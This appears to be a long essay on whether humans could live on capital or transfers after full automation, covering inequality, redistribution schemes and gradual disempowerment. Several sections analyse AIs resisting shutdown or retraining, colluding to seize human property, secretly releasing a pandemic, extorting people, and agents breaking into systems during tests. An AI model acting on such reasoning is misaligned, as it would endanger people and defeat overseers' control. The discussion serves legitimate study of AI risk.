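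Since the 1990s, the wealth of people with at least a hundred million has grown by about 8 per cent a year, nearly twice the rate for the bottom half of the population, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary*. At 8 per cent a year, wealth grows tenfold in 30 years, compared with a little less than fourfold at just over 4 per cent.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could reach something like 0.95 after full automation, even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

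Even with inequality this extreme, everyone could have a comfortable retirement if output grew enough. Suppose the richest 1 per cent receive 96 per cent of all income and everyone else shares the remaining 4 per cent equally, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.95. If output had grown a hundredfold, the 99 per cent would live on about four times today's average income. If it had grown only tenfold, they would live on about 40 per cent of today's average, which would not be enough for a comfortable retirement without redistribution.

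### What would stop the spiral?

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that the owners of capital would ever receive all income. He points out that the progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes last year's AI obsolete. If a machine loses 30 per cent of its value in a year and investors want a net return of 3 per cent, they will buy another only if it earns at least 33 per cent. Once extra machines earn less than that, capital stops outgrowing labour, and workers keep some share of income. The owners' share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

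That difference matters a great deal to Ben. If workers kept 20 per cent of an output ten times as large, their total pay would be more than three times what it is now, and few of them would have to retire. Trammell and Patel's conclusion depends on the strong assumption that extra machines stay profitable however many there are. But Albrecht's result concerns total pay, much of which could go to a few very well-paid people.

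Others expect people to keep buying from other people. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that audiences will still want human performers, artists and podcasters. In the interview with Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if it was made by a person than by an AI. When there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same for the AI-made one. That suggests buyers were paying partly for a connection with the artist, which is hard to sell in bulk.

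Trammell replies in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) that people also have limited time. A robot taxi with a good entertainment system could draw passengers away from human drivers even if the drivers worked for free, and a machine-made film could leave people less time for the theatre. Arts, entertainment and recreation now account for only 1.1 per cent of US output, and wages in that sector for less than 0.6 per cent. Trammell still thinks wages might rise in absolute terms. Even so, someone like Chanda would need customers who could afford her work and preferred it to other ways of spending their evening.

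Thompson also asks why owning robots would matter if they could meet everyone's material needs. It would matter because someone has to decide to supply people who cannot pay. Robots could grow enough food for Chanda, but their owners might have no reason to send it to her. Many people already go hungry today even though farmers could feed them.

### Would charity be enough?

Alexander puts some hope in the generosity of the rich. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* is written for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear falling into a "permanent underclass". Alexander thinks very few possible futures lie between extinction and plenty for all. He tells his readers they will be fine even in those few, where a handful of oligarchs own nearly everything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 per cent of his wealth, so Alexander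 argues that their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander was more cautious in his earlier essay, where he expected less redistribution than today but thought a tiny amount, together with private charity, might let even the poor live like kings.

Whether charity would be enough depends on how rich the donors become. Laine calculated that 1 per cent of American billionaires' wealth could give every person on Earth $500,000 once that wealth had grown about 70,000-fold. After a tenfold rise, the same share would give each person a single payment of about $70. If the billionaires gave 10 per cent, as Amodei has promised to do, the payment would be about $700. Alexander's joke about galaxies is therefore fair to his argument, which needs growth on roughly the scale of Laine's calculation. Charity could not replace Ben's wage after the tenfold growth that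 Barnett and colleagues call very conservative, and in the meantime he would have no right to demand it.

### How could the money reach people?

In the interview, Trammell separated how a government raises the money from how it hands it out, two choices that people often treat as one. The government could tax widely and then send everyone cash, build up a public fund, or buy shares and give them away. The main schemes differ most in whom they cover.

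| Scheme | Who pays | Who benefits | Does it cross borders? | What exists already |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Taxpayers | Usually citizens or residents | Only as foreign aid | State pensions and welfare |
| Public wealth fund | Taxpayers, or the state from oil and other income | Citizens of the state that owns it | It can invest abroad but usually pays at home | Alaska's oil fund pays residents a yearly dividend |
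| Shares for everyone | Taxpayers, when the government buys the shares | People who qualify for an account | The shares can be foreign | The US gives $1,000 to each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, to invest in shares |
| Tax on capital or compute | Owners, and perhaps workers through lower wages | Whoever the government spends it on | Only if states agree to share it | Taxes on profits, dividends and property |
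| Windfall pledge | Owners of AI firms | Whoever the pledge names | Yes, if the firm chooses | Amodei's pledge, though that is personal |

Cash payments can reach people soonest. Imas noted that a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes and shrinks as people earn more, would guarantee people a minimum income from the day it became law. Shares take years to produce much income. The $1,000 American accounts would bring in about $50 a year at today's returns, and only $1,250 a year even if that amount rose 25-fold.

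Imas still preferred some form of shared ownership, because people who live on government payments depend on whoever is in power. Shares would give them their own property, though someone must choose which companies to invest in before anyone knows which will succeed. Trammell and Patel add that people might sell their shares and be left with nothing, and suggest that governments may need to limit how fast people can spend this wealth.

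Trammell and Patel would raise the money by taxing capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes and especially for large inheritances. Albrecht objects that workers would end up paying. If savers insist on 5 per cent after tax and the government takes half of their return, they will invest only in machines that earn at least 10 per cent. Firms then build fewer machines, and workers with fewer machines earn less. The objection is strongest while most people still have wages. Once wages are close to zero, they can't fall much further, but slower growth would still shrink the payments that people live on. Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would slow growth, probably by more than it does today. In a later addition to their essay, they say that a flat tax on consumption would avoid this but would let ownership become increasingly concentrated.

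Capital can also move to countries with lower taxes. If one of two countries raises its tax and investors put all their new money into the other, the low-tax country needs around a decade to build up twice as much capital as its neighbour at a return of 5 per cent. At 100 per cent, it needs less than a year. Governments have sometimes forced tax havens to cooperate. Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy after the US passed a law in 2010 that imposed a 30 per cent tax on payments from America to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers. But a haven full of robot factories might soon have a larger economy than the countries putting pressure on it, which would make it harder to force.

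A tax on compute would be narrower and would mostly benefit states that host data centres. Chanda's government could tax the AI services that people buy in her country, but the tax would raise little if few people there had any income to spend.

Economists have started to call for action but have not agreed on a scheme. In July 2026, many economists, including some of the most influential, signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, Smith (2026) explains that he had not signed because he wanted to know exactly what the actions were.

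Money from a windfall pledge could reach Chanda without her own government having to tax or buy anything. An AI firm would promise to give away part of any profits above a very high level, such as 1 per cent of world output. If world output rose from about $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion and a firm gave away half a per cent of that output, everyone on Earth would receive roughly $600 a year. That is less than a third of Chanda's old wage. The firm would also have to be willing to make the promise and still be able to keep it when the profits came.

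## Why would AI agents respect human property?

Shares, pensions and windfall pledges can pay for a retirement only if nobody takes the money first, and AI agents that do most of the world's work may be able to take it. Barnett's claim is supposed to hold even if many of these agents are unaligned, so it can't depend on their kindness. He argues that respecting human property would serve their own goals better than theft or war. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), the published version of the paper Barnett cited in 2024, develops this argument in the most detail.

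### Why each side might strike first

The AIs in their argument have goals that conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning they have some chance of defeating humanity but might lose. Under present law, such an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40 per cent of its goals would rather run one that shares 80 per cent, so it has reason to shut the first one down or retrain it. The AI couldn't pursue its goals after that, so it has reason to resist. Since the police and the army would help the company, the AI also has reason to disable them and anyone else who might help.

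Salib and Goldstein treat all humans as one player in a game and all AIs as the other. Each player can attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff, and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

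If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 3,000 by ignoring them too and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, the AIs get nothing by ignoring them and 1,000 by fighting back. Attacking is better for the AIs either way, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both attack and end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order depends on the assumptions that striking first is a large advantage and that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over.

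Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because an AI that already expects its owner to shut it down has little more to lose. A legal right not to be deleted might help, but only in some versions of the game. Suppose this right gives obedient AIs 1,500 and leaves the humans who exploit them with 3,500. The AIs then prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting the AIs to leaving them alone for 3,000. But if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides have only 3,999 to divide. The AIs still need more than 1,000 to obey, so humans would get less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone.

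### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. They use a model of a single sale to show why contracts matter. The seller values some goods at 1, the buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. In this table the buyer's payoff comes first.

| | No enforceable contract | Enforceable contract |
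|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays, seller delivers | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Buyer doesn't pay, seller delivers | 5 / 0 | 2 / 2 |
| Buyer pays, seller doesn't deliver | 0 / 5 | 2 / 2 |
| Neither keeps the bargain | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Without a court, the human and the AI each do better by cheating, so they make no sale and both keep a payoff of 1. If a court makes cheats pay compensation, the payoff from cheating is only 2, and both do better by keeping their word. An AI could then design a vaccine for someone in return for computing time, and both would be better off. Courts can enforce any number of small bargains like this, but a contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner would leave no court in which to sue.

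The last step is to let the players choose between war and trade, over and over. Each round of trade brings both sides 3, and then they play again. An attack ends the game, and attacking a peaceful partner brings 5,000. After 1,667 rounds, trade has brought each side 5,001. If it goes on for at least that long, the choice looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
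| AIs trade | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Each side now does best by trading, provided the other side trades too. If either side expects an attack, it should still attack, since 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that peace therefore depends on trust. If trade yields a total of 5,001, a player would have to be 99.9 per cent sure of the other's peaceful intentions before trading made sense. If it yields 10,000, 17 per cent would be enough. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while AIs are still weak, because humans would then be giving up something they could have kept, which makes their intentions easier to believe.

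Peace also requires trade to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of rounds needed. But it could defeat the argument. If there is more than a 1 in 1,667 chance that trade ends after any given round, its expected value never reaches 5,000, however many rounds the game allows. The payoffs are invented, so the exact figure means little, but AIs would still have to expect humans to remain useful for a long time.

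Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies involved only people, so they provide little evidence about partners whose abilities are very unequal.

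### What does a retiree have to offer?

The argument that AIs would respect human property in order to trade with humans is weakest when human work no longer earns a living, which is also when a comfortable retirement starts. Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans have nothing to offer, AIs will do best by seizing what humans own. They hope comparative advantage will keep human labour valuable. In their example, an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It could repair its own servers, but steering repair robots would take computing power away from the search for primes. So it gives people something in return for doing the repairs, perhaps the formula for a vaccine.

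This works if the AI is short of computer chips, which people do not need to survive. If it is short of energy, keeping a human technician alive uses energy the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein say this AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Trade gives workers much more protection than it gives people who live on what they own. If AIs kill a technician, they lose all the repairs she would have done, but a data centre keeps running if they kill its owner. An AI that pays him $1 million a year in rent would save that money by taking the building. Retirees would need theft itself to be risky, because the thieves might lose a fight, destroy what they wanted or face punishment.

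Salib and Goldstein suggest ways humans could discourage AIs from attacking them. A system for shutting down dangerous AIs could deter an attack even if it worked only some of the time. Humans could also build a "dead-hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to seize power. Losing that production would hurt AIs more than people. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving themselves without human oversight, and could deny them the right to copy themselves freely.

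These limits matter because AIs could use their property rights to become much stronger. If trade only postponed a war, that war could then be worse for humans than an early one. Salib and Goldstein write that "we are dead either way" if AIs are already strong enough to win while losing almost nothing, since rights would make no difference to them.

### The comparison with pensioners

Dwarkesh Patel, Trammell's co-author, thinks AIs might support humans the way American workers support old people. He estimates that someone with a six-figure income pays roughly a fifth of it to support old people, mostly strangers. Even if she doesn't care about them, she pays because living as an outlaw or moving abroad would be worse for her. She might reconsider if the tax rose to 99 per cent or the law forbade her to work, and Patel warns against putting AIs in that position.

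Supporting humans could cost AIs much less than this. In the earlier example where output grew fortyfold, 2.5 per cent of it was enough to keep the average human income at its old level. That is an eighth of the share Patel's worker gives up.

But some of her reasons to accept the tax would not apply to an AI. She expects to grow old and draw a pension herself. Her parents may already live on one, and without it she might have to support them. An AI will never become an old human and has no human parents to support. Pensioners also vote, though human votes may count for less once governments no longer need human workers. The American system shows that workers will pay large sums to strangers for decades when nearly all of them expect to receive the same support later, but it is much weaker evidence about payers who never expect to benefit.

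In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett pointed out that today's AIs may one day be much less capable than newer ones. They might therefore favour a norm against harming less capable agents, which would protect humans too. This could give AIs a reason to protect humans, much as expecting to grow old gives workers a reason to protect old people.

A norm of protecting older agents would give AIs a reason to protect older AIs rather than humans. People look after the elderly but don't give pigs the same protection, and AIs could make a similar distinction. Some AIs might not need the norm, because they could upgrade themselves or build successors with the same goals. The others would have to believe that more powerful AIs would honour it later, when nobody could force them to.

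### Are the weak worth robbing?

Barnett also argues that AIs would have less reason to attack humans as humans became weaker. Hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today, so almost nobody has reason to fight them. If they ran the world's major governments, people who hated their policies would have a reason. He anticipates the objection that people kill wild animals without hostility when they clear forests. He replies that humans differ from animals because they can negotiate and make agreements, and they might enhance their own minds to keep up with AIs.

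This is a good argument about removing an opponent, but a robber wants the victim's property, even if the victim is no threat. Hunter-gatherers lost much of their land when settlers wanted it, and billions of comfortable retirees would own a great deal that AIs could use.

Salib and Goldstein mention a case in which people were attacked because they were both weak and wealthy. Portuguese inquisitors singled out the wealthiest Jewish merchants because they could seize their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, since they couldn't recover their loans from people in prison. Portugal lost trade, but the Inquisition kept the assets and used them to find more victims. This case also bears on Hanson's hope that AIs would respect our property to preserve the law they use among themselves. Robbing humans might well alarm other AIs with property to lose, but the damage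 to trade in Portugal did not stop the inquisitors.

Byrnes thinks AIs that care nothing for humans could all gain by agreeing to kill us and divide what we own, and he expects competent AIs to be able to organise this. Barnett's argument has more force if the human share is small. Suppose humans own 5 per cent of all wealth and AIs own the rest. A war that destroyed more than 5 per cent of the total would leave the AIs poorer even if they were certain to win. If humans owned only 1 per cent, destroying more than 1 per cent would be enough. A small share therefore gives humans some protection, but only while war remains destructive, and AIs may learn to fight with very little damage to anything they value.

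The calculation also treats the AIs as one owner, but a single AI might gain far more from a crime if others bear most of the losses. In Byrnes's example, an AI has a contract with people who manage their side of it badly, and it expects its wealth to double if they fall ill and die. It might secretly release a new disease even with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught.

Barnett replied that a pandemic in the near future would cause a recession and survivors would retaliate. He thought humans would eventually matter too little to the economy for AIs to have a compelling reason to harm them. But the AI in the example has a reason, the gain from its contract, and it would still have that reason if humans mattered little to everyone else.

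Shlegeris thought the disagreement was mostly about how AI will develop. Barnett expects abilities to grow gradually across many systems, which would make a joint seizure of property harder to organise and easier to resist. Salib and Goldstein find it plausible that the first human-level AI would act as a single agent, even with millions of copies, if the copies shared their goals and could coordinate. In that case the copies would not have to negotiate an agreement to seize property.

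### Bargaining with someone who can kill you

Barnett draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war because bargaining fails, and that a difference in values alone does not explain it. War destroys resources, so some peaceful division is normally better for both sides. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each more than that.

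Byrnes answered that such a bargain can amount to extortion. An AI that could profit from a pandemic might offer not to release one if humans doubled its wealth. Humans would pay because the alternative is worse, and the AI would get its money without any risk. But it could return five minutes later and demand far more, or another AI could make the same threat. Sometimes an AI would make no offer, because it could start a pandemic in secret but might not be able to threaten one openly. And as war became less risky for AIs, their terms would get harsher. Byrnes imagines a final offer that lets humans die painlessly if they don't resist, after which the AIs take everything.

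Changing the numbers in Salib and Goldstein's example shows how this could happen. The third column gives the range of human shares that both sides would prefer to war. The last column shows how much output would have to grow to keep average human income at its old level if human income fell to that share of the total.

| AIs' chance of winning | Resources that war destroys | Human share under a peaceful deal | Growth in output needed |
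|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% | 1.7 to 2.5 times |
| 90% | 20% | 8% to 28% | 3.6 to 12.5 times |
| 99% | 2% | 1% to 3% | 34 to 102 times |
| 99% | 50% | 0.5% to 50.5% | 2 to 200 times |

Both sides prefer a deal to war in every row, so Fearon's point holds. But in the third row, people would have less than a third of today's income even after tenfold growth. The last row shows what a dead-hand system might achieve. AIs would give humans as much as half of everything to avoid setting it off, but humans would accept almost nothing rather than fight a war they would probably lose. The division would depend on who bargained better.

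Barnett replies that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. This can be true even under severe extortion if growth is large. In the earlier example where AI workers kept their earnings, human income rose sixteenfold, so extortionists could take nearly 94 per cent of it without leaving people poorer than before.

If AI agents can extort humans, a larger economy does not limit what they can demand. When trade is voluntary, a person can refuse an offer she dislikes and keep what she has, so trade tends to leave her better off. A victim of extortion does not have that option. She might hand over everything she owns to stay alive, including the house she had before there were any AIs.

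Barnett's reply therefore assumes that something limits the demands. Human gangsters often leave a shopkeeper enough money to stay in business, because they want him to pay again next year. That motive would not protect retirees, whose land and machines would keep producing without them. They would need police who could catch the extortionists, other AIs willing to defend them, or weapons of their own. Even then, retirees might be worse off than with AI tools that could not threaten them.

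### Would AIs have a conscience about theft?

Most people do not routinely consider whether they could get away with murder. Byrnes thinks this is because almost everyone has an inborn wish to do what the people they respect would approve of. He estimates that about 1 per cent of people lack this wish, including one he knew, a habitual liar who became head of research at a major American university. A society can cope with a few such people because nearly everyone else believes in its rules and will punish those who break them, even at some personal sacrifice. Byrnes doubts that the same rules would survive if 99 per cent of the population lacked this wish.

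Barnett gives more credit to culture. He argues that people adopted property rights and contract law because they made cooperation easier, and only later came to feel that breaking them was wrong. Deception is uncommon because it usually fails. Where it works, it spreads, as when students began to cheat with ChatGPT, and institutions then have to change the rules. Barnett expects rational AIs that face the same cooperation problems to develop similar motives.

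Byrnes and Barnett could both be partly right. Property law may be a human invention that works only because people have an inborn concern for their reputation. Cheating at school supports Byrnes's view more than Barnett's, since many students broke the rules as soon as it was easy and safe. Barnett suggests that schools might respond by supervising students' work, but that requires honest supervisors.

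Another commenter pointed out that companies and states can be ruthless too, yet laws and institutions restrain them fairly well. Byrnes replied that the people who run them need breathable air like everyone else. Companies have nevertheless concealed the dangers of their products and gained influence over their regulators. A company also has to hire people who may not share its aims, while an AI could expand by making copies that do.

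Byrnes's argument is strongest for AIs that have no concern for humans. But an unaligned AI might want paperclips above all and still have acquired an aversion to killing from the human writing its developers trained it on. If human property is safe for this reason, it is safe because the AIs are partly aligned, and less because of the incentives Barnett describes.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. In one case, hundreds of agents took part. These incidents support Byrnes's view that AIs will sometimes break the law, and do so together, when it helps them complete a task. But the agents had no property to lose and no lawful way to earn any, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether owning property would make AIs more law-abiding.

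### Who would catch the thieves?

Barnett's paperclip maker obeys the law because it could be imprisoned or switched off for stealing. Patel's taxpayer obeys because breaking the law would cost her more than paying. Both arguments depend on someone enforcing the rules, and Byrnes points out that the enforcers might break them too. It is comparatively easy to keep nearly all police officers, judges and tax inspectors honest when most people want to be honest anyway. If everyone were selfish and indifferent to norms, we would have to worry about any enforcer with access to weapons or money, and that they might all change sides together.

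While humans staff the courts and the police, an AI that robs people has good reason to fear punishment. If AIs take over that work, it will mainly have to fear other AIs, which will need a reason to punish crimes against humans. They might punish all theft alike to protect their own property, or punish crimes against humans because humans could still dismiss them if they didn't.

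## Would governments keep supporting people they no longer depend on?

A retiree could lose her income even if every AI obeyed the law. Her government could raise her taxes, let inflation erode her pension or decide that people like her no longer qualify. In the earlier example, Ben owns nothing and lives on $150,000 a year from the government. If Congress repealed the payment ten years later, he would have no job to go back to, and he couldn't put pressure on Congress by striking because he would have no work to withhold.

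### What a state needs its people for

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence a state in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting or protesting, and without trying, because the state needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government that ruins these people becomes poorer and weaker. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence protects people more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

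States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law, and both countries became democracies after two generations. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces, so he can't harm their families too much.

AI could remove these protections one at a time. If AI firms produce most of the output, they will also pay most of the tax, and the treasury will lose little when citizens are sick or badly educated. If machines do the work of police and soldiers, no officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. Better surveillance might let the state stop a protest before it starts. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws so complicated that citizens can't challenge them without an AI's help.

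Governments could replace human officials with AI without anyone planning it. A country that keeps human generals and administrators might fall behind one that doesn't. Rulers may also prefer officials who take no bribes and have no political following of their own. Each replacement could improve public services, and crime might fall. Elections could continue, with politicians asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean.

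A government that no longer needed Ben would have less reason to pay him, though that alone wouldn't give it a reason to stop. The law, elections and public sympathy might still protect him. But supporting him costs money that the government could spend on something else, and cutting his payment would carry less risk than when it needed him.

### Why one loss leads to another

Voters might use the state to protect themselves from changes in the economy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that economic power can also shape the state. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence government policy and public attitudes to smoking. AI firms could do the same with far more money, and the rules they obtained would make them even richer.

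Culture might protect people less than it used to. Until now, ideas have needed human followers to spread them, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another, a harmful belief could keep spreading even as its human followers suffered. People who get their news and advice from AI systems might also come to accept changes they would once have opposed.

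A government funded by workers' taxes depends on those workers, but redistribution makes citizens depend on the government for their income. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that using the state to repair the economy leaves people more dependent on a state that is losing its reasons to serve them. This supports Imas's preference for shared ownership over cash payments, though Ben would still need courts to enforce his claim to any shares.

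Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might lose influence but stay rich for some time on income from capital or government payments. Barnett would call this peaceful disempowerment and could accept it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that it would not last. AI firms might outbid people for land and energy, or stop maintaining supply chains that only humans need, until people could no longer meet their basic needs. They think this could plausibly end in human extinction, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

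*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a related one by Kasirzadeh (2025) for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. That assumption might not hold, because many people would probably lose their jobs before their governments stopped needing their labour and taxes. Millions of unemployed voters could then demand limits on automation or a permanent claim on its profits. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that any country that slowed down would fear falling behind its rivals. Their argument then depends on how strong this competition is and whether countries can agree to limit it.

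Nobody can test the whole argument yet, because every state still depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as AI's share of output, separate from that of labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. If these figures rose substantially in some countries while citizens kept their benefits and their power to dismiss governments, the argument would look weaker.

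### What happens in countries that live on oil?

Some states, which economists call rentier states, live mainly on income from a natural resource instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI able to replace workers would give every government similar incentives. In Drago and Laine's view, states and companies invest in ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. A state that earns its money from AI would lose the financial reason to build schools or support the unemployed. They name this effect after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict countries rich in oil or minerals.

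Their first example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has more than $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals. About 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But Congo has suffered long wars, and minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, so we can learn little from it about what a government does with easy money. The broader research is more useful. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by Smith and Waldner, summarises two decades of work in which many scholars claim that states with oil are more likely to be autocratic, have weak bureaucracies, grow slowly and suffer civil conflict.

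The comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, shows how differently resource-rich governments can treat their people. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then spent decades under a single autocrat, and each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

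Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want first to stay in power and then to enrich themselves, so they pay for welfare when they fear a revolt, as the rulers of most Gulf monarchies did. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI. A ruler could withdraw the benefits once the danger had passed, and with good surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, he might not need to fear a revolt at all.

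Qatar, which Barnett and colleagues offer as a model for human retirement, is also a rentier state. They report that its citizens receive minimum pensions worth more than $5,700 a month and can retire at 50. Migrant workers can't claim most such benefits, so the benefits depend much more on citizenship than on work. This counts against the simplest version of the intelligence curse, in which governments neglect anyone whose work they don't need. But Qatar's rulers still have to worry about what citizens might do to them, so we can't infer from this example how they would treat people who could no longer threaten them.

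Norway has done better than any of these countries. *Escaping the Resource Curse and the Dutch Disease?* (Røed Larsen, 2004) reports that Norway had long been poorer than its Scandinavian neighbours when oil production began in the early 1970s, but had overtaken Denmark and Sweden by the 1990s. The state brought the oil wealth under political control by taking a large part in production and taxing it heavily, according to *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005). Norway's public fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person.

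Drago and Laine attribute this success to good government. Norway was a well-run democracy with little corruption before it found oil. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already relatively democratic did not. This supports Barnett and colleagues' confidence in rich democracies, which would also have strong institutions before the new wealth arrived.

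Norway is a poor test of what would happen under full automation, though, because the state still needs Norwegians. Oil brings in only about 30 per cent of its revenue, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, and people staff its offices, hospitals and army. Norway shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but a state with a fully automated economy would also have to stay democratic after its citizens had lost most of their means of pressuring it besides voting.

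Oil states also have one reason to educate their people that wouldn't apply to AI states. Saudi Arabia can't rely on oil forever, so it is trying to develop other industries, and it has reformed its treatment of women at the same time. AI doesn't run out, so a government living on it wouldn't need to prepare for a time when its people must earn the country's income again.

### Could a generous country keep up?

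Even a government that wanted to support its people might worry about competition from other states. Drago and Laine think a state that taxed AI firms to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind states that didn't. The growth formula from Coefficient Giving illustrates how fast this could happen. Suppose that each year a dollar of machinery yields 50 cents of output and 5 per cent of machinery wears out. One country gives 13 per cent of its output to retirees and invests 20 per cent. Its rival gives retirees nothing and invests 33 per cent. The first country grows by 5 per cent a year and the rival by 11.5 per cent, so after about twelve years the rival's economy has doubled relative to the first country's.

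This would be a serious problem for a country at risk of invasion. But the calculation assumes that every dollar for retirees comes out of investment. Rich owners also spend money on themselves, and a government that taxed this spending could pay retirees without building fewer machines. The country that spent less on retirees would gain an advantage only if its rulers invested what they saved rather than spending it on themselves.

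In the past, technology has changed how many people a state needs. Drago and Laine cite McInnes and colleagues, who argue that bronze was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could have bronze weapons, and that this elite dominated everyone else. Iron was cheaper, so states could arm large parts of their populations, and power became less concentrated. Drone armies might concentrate power again by letting a few owners defeat everyone else.

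In his earlier essay, *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine was less worried about money because governments could afford a basic income. *The Intelligence Curse* is about whether they would still want to pay it.

### What happened to the landowners?

Barnett's retirees would resemble Europe's old landed aristocracy, who lived on rents while other people worked. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that this resemblance should worry us. Just before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within one or two centuries they had become a minor force, even in many countries where nobody took their land by violence.

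Part of his explanation is that the valuable kinds of capital changed. Farmland had steady, modest returns, while factories and railways, many of them built by newcomers, grew much faster. Landowners could have bought shares in everything, but the biggest gains often went to firms that didn't exist yet or needed little outside money. Landowners also couldn't judge how much a factory would earn on a given site, so they rented out the land for too little and the industrialist kept the difference. Even an owner who invests well may have little control over managers who know the business better.

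These leaks compound with each round of investment. If the original owners keep 99 per cent of their share of the economy each round, they have half their original share left after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks they would probably keep less than 50 per cent each round. At 50 per cent, they would have about 3 per cent of their original share left after five rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter, so AI could dilute human ownership much faster than industry diluted the aristocracy's.

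Barnett replies that the same history illustrates peaceful disempowerment, because the class lost influence while many of its members prospered. Some went into industry, and most of the new wealth came from growth rather than from them. Millidge largely agrees about living standards. He expects people to live much better during the transition than they do now, and thinks their political power may outlast their economic power and give them a generous welfare state. He worries mainly about who will control the future.

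Piketty estimates that farmland made up well over half of all wealth in Britain and France in the early eighteenth century, and makes up less than 2 per cent today. If its share fell from 60 per cent to 2 per cent, the same fields would still be worth more than before if total wealth had grown more than thirtyfold, as Britain's has. So a family that kept its land could be richer in absolute terms despite losing nearly all of its relative position.

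Britain's great landowners struggled to keep their land. In 1909 the House of Lords, where they sat, rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. Two years later, it lost its power to block such laws. The top rate of estate duty, a tax on what people left when they died, rose from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent in 1949. At 80 per cent, an estate taxed in full at two deaths would shrink to 4 per cent of its size, which would more than cancel a twentyfold rise in value, though many families avoided much of the tax. Human retirees who had lost political power could also lose their property by legal means.

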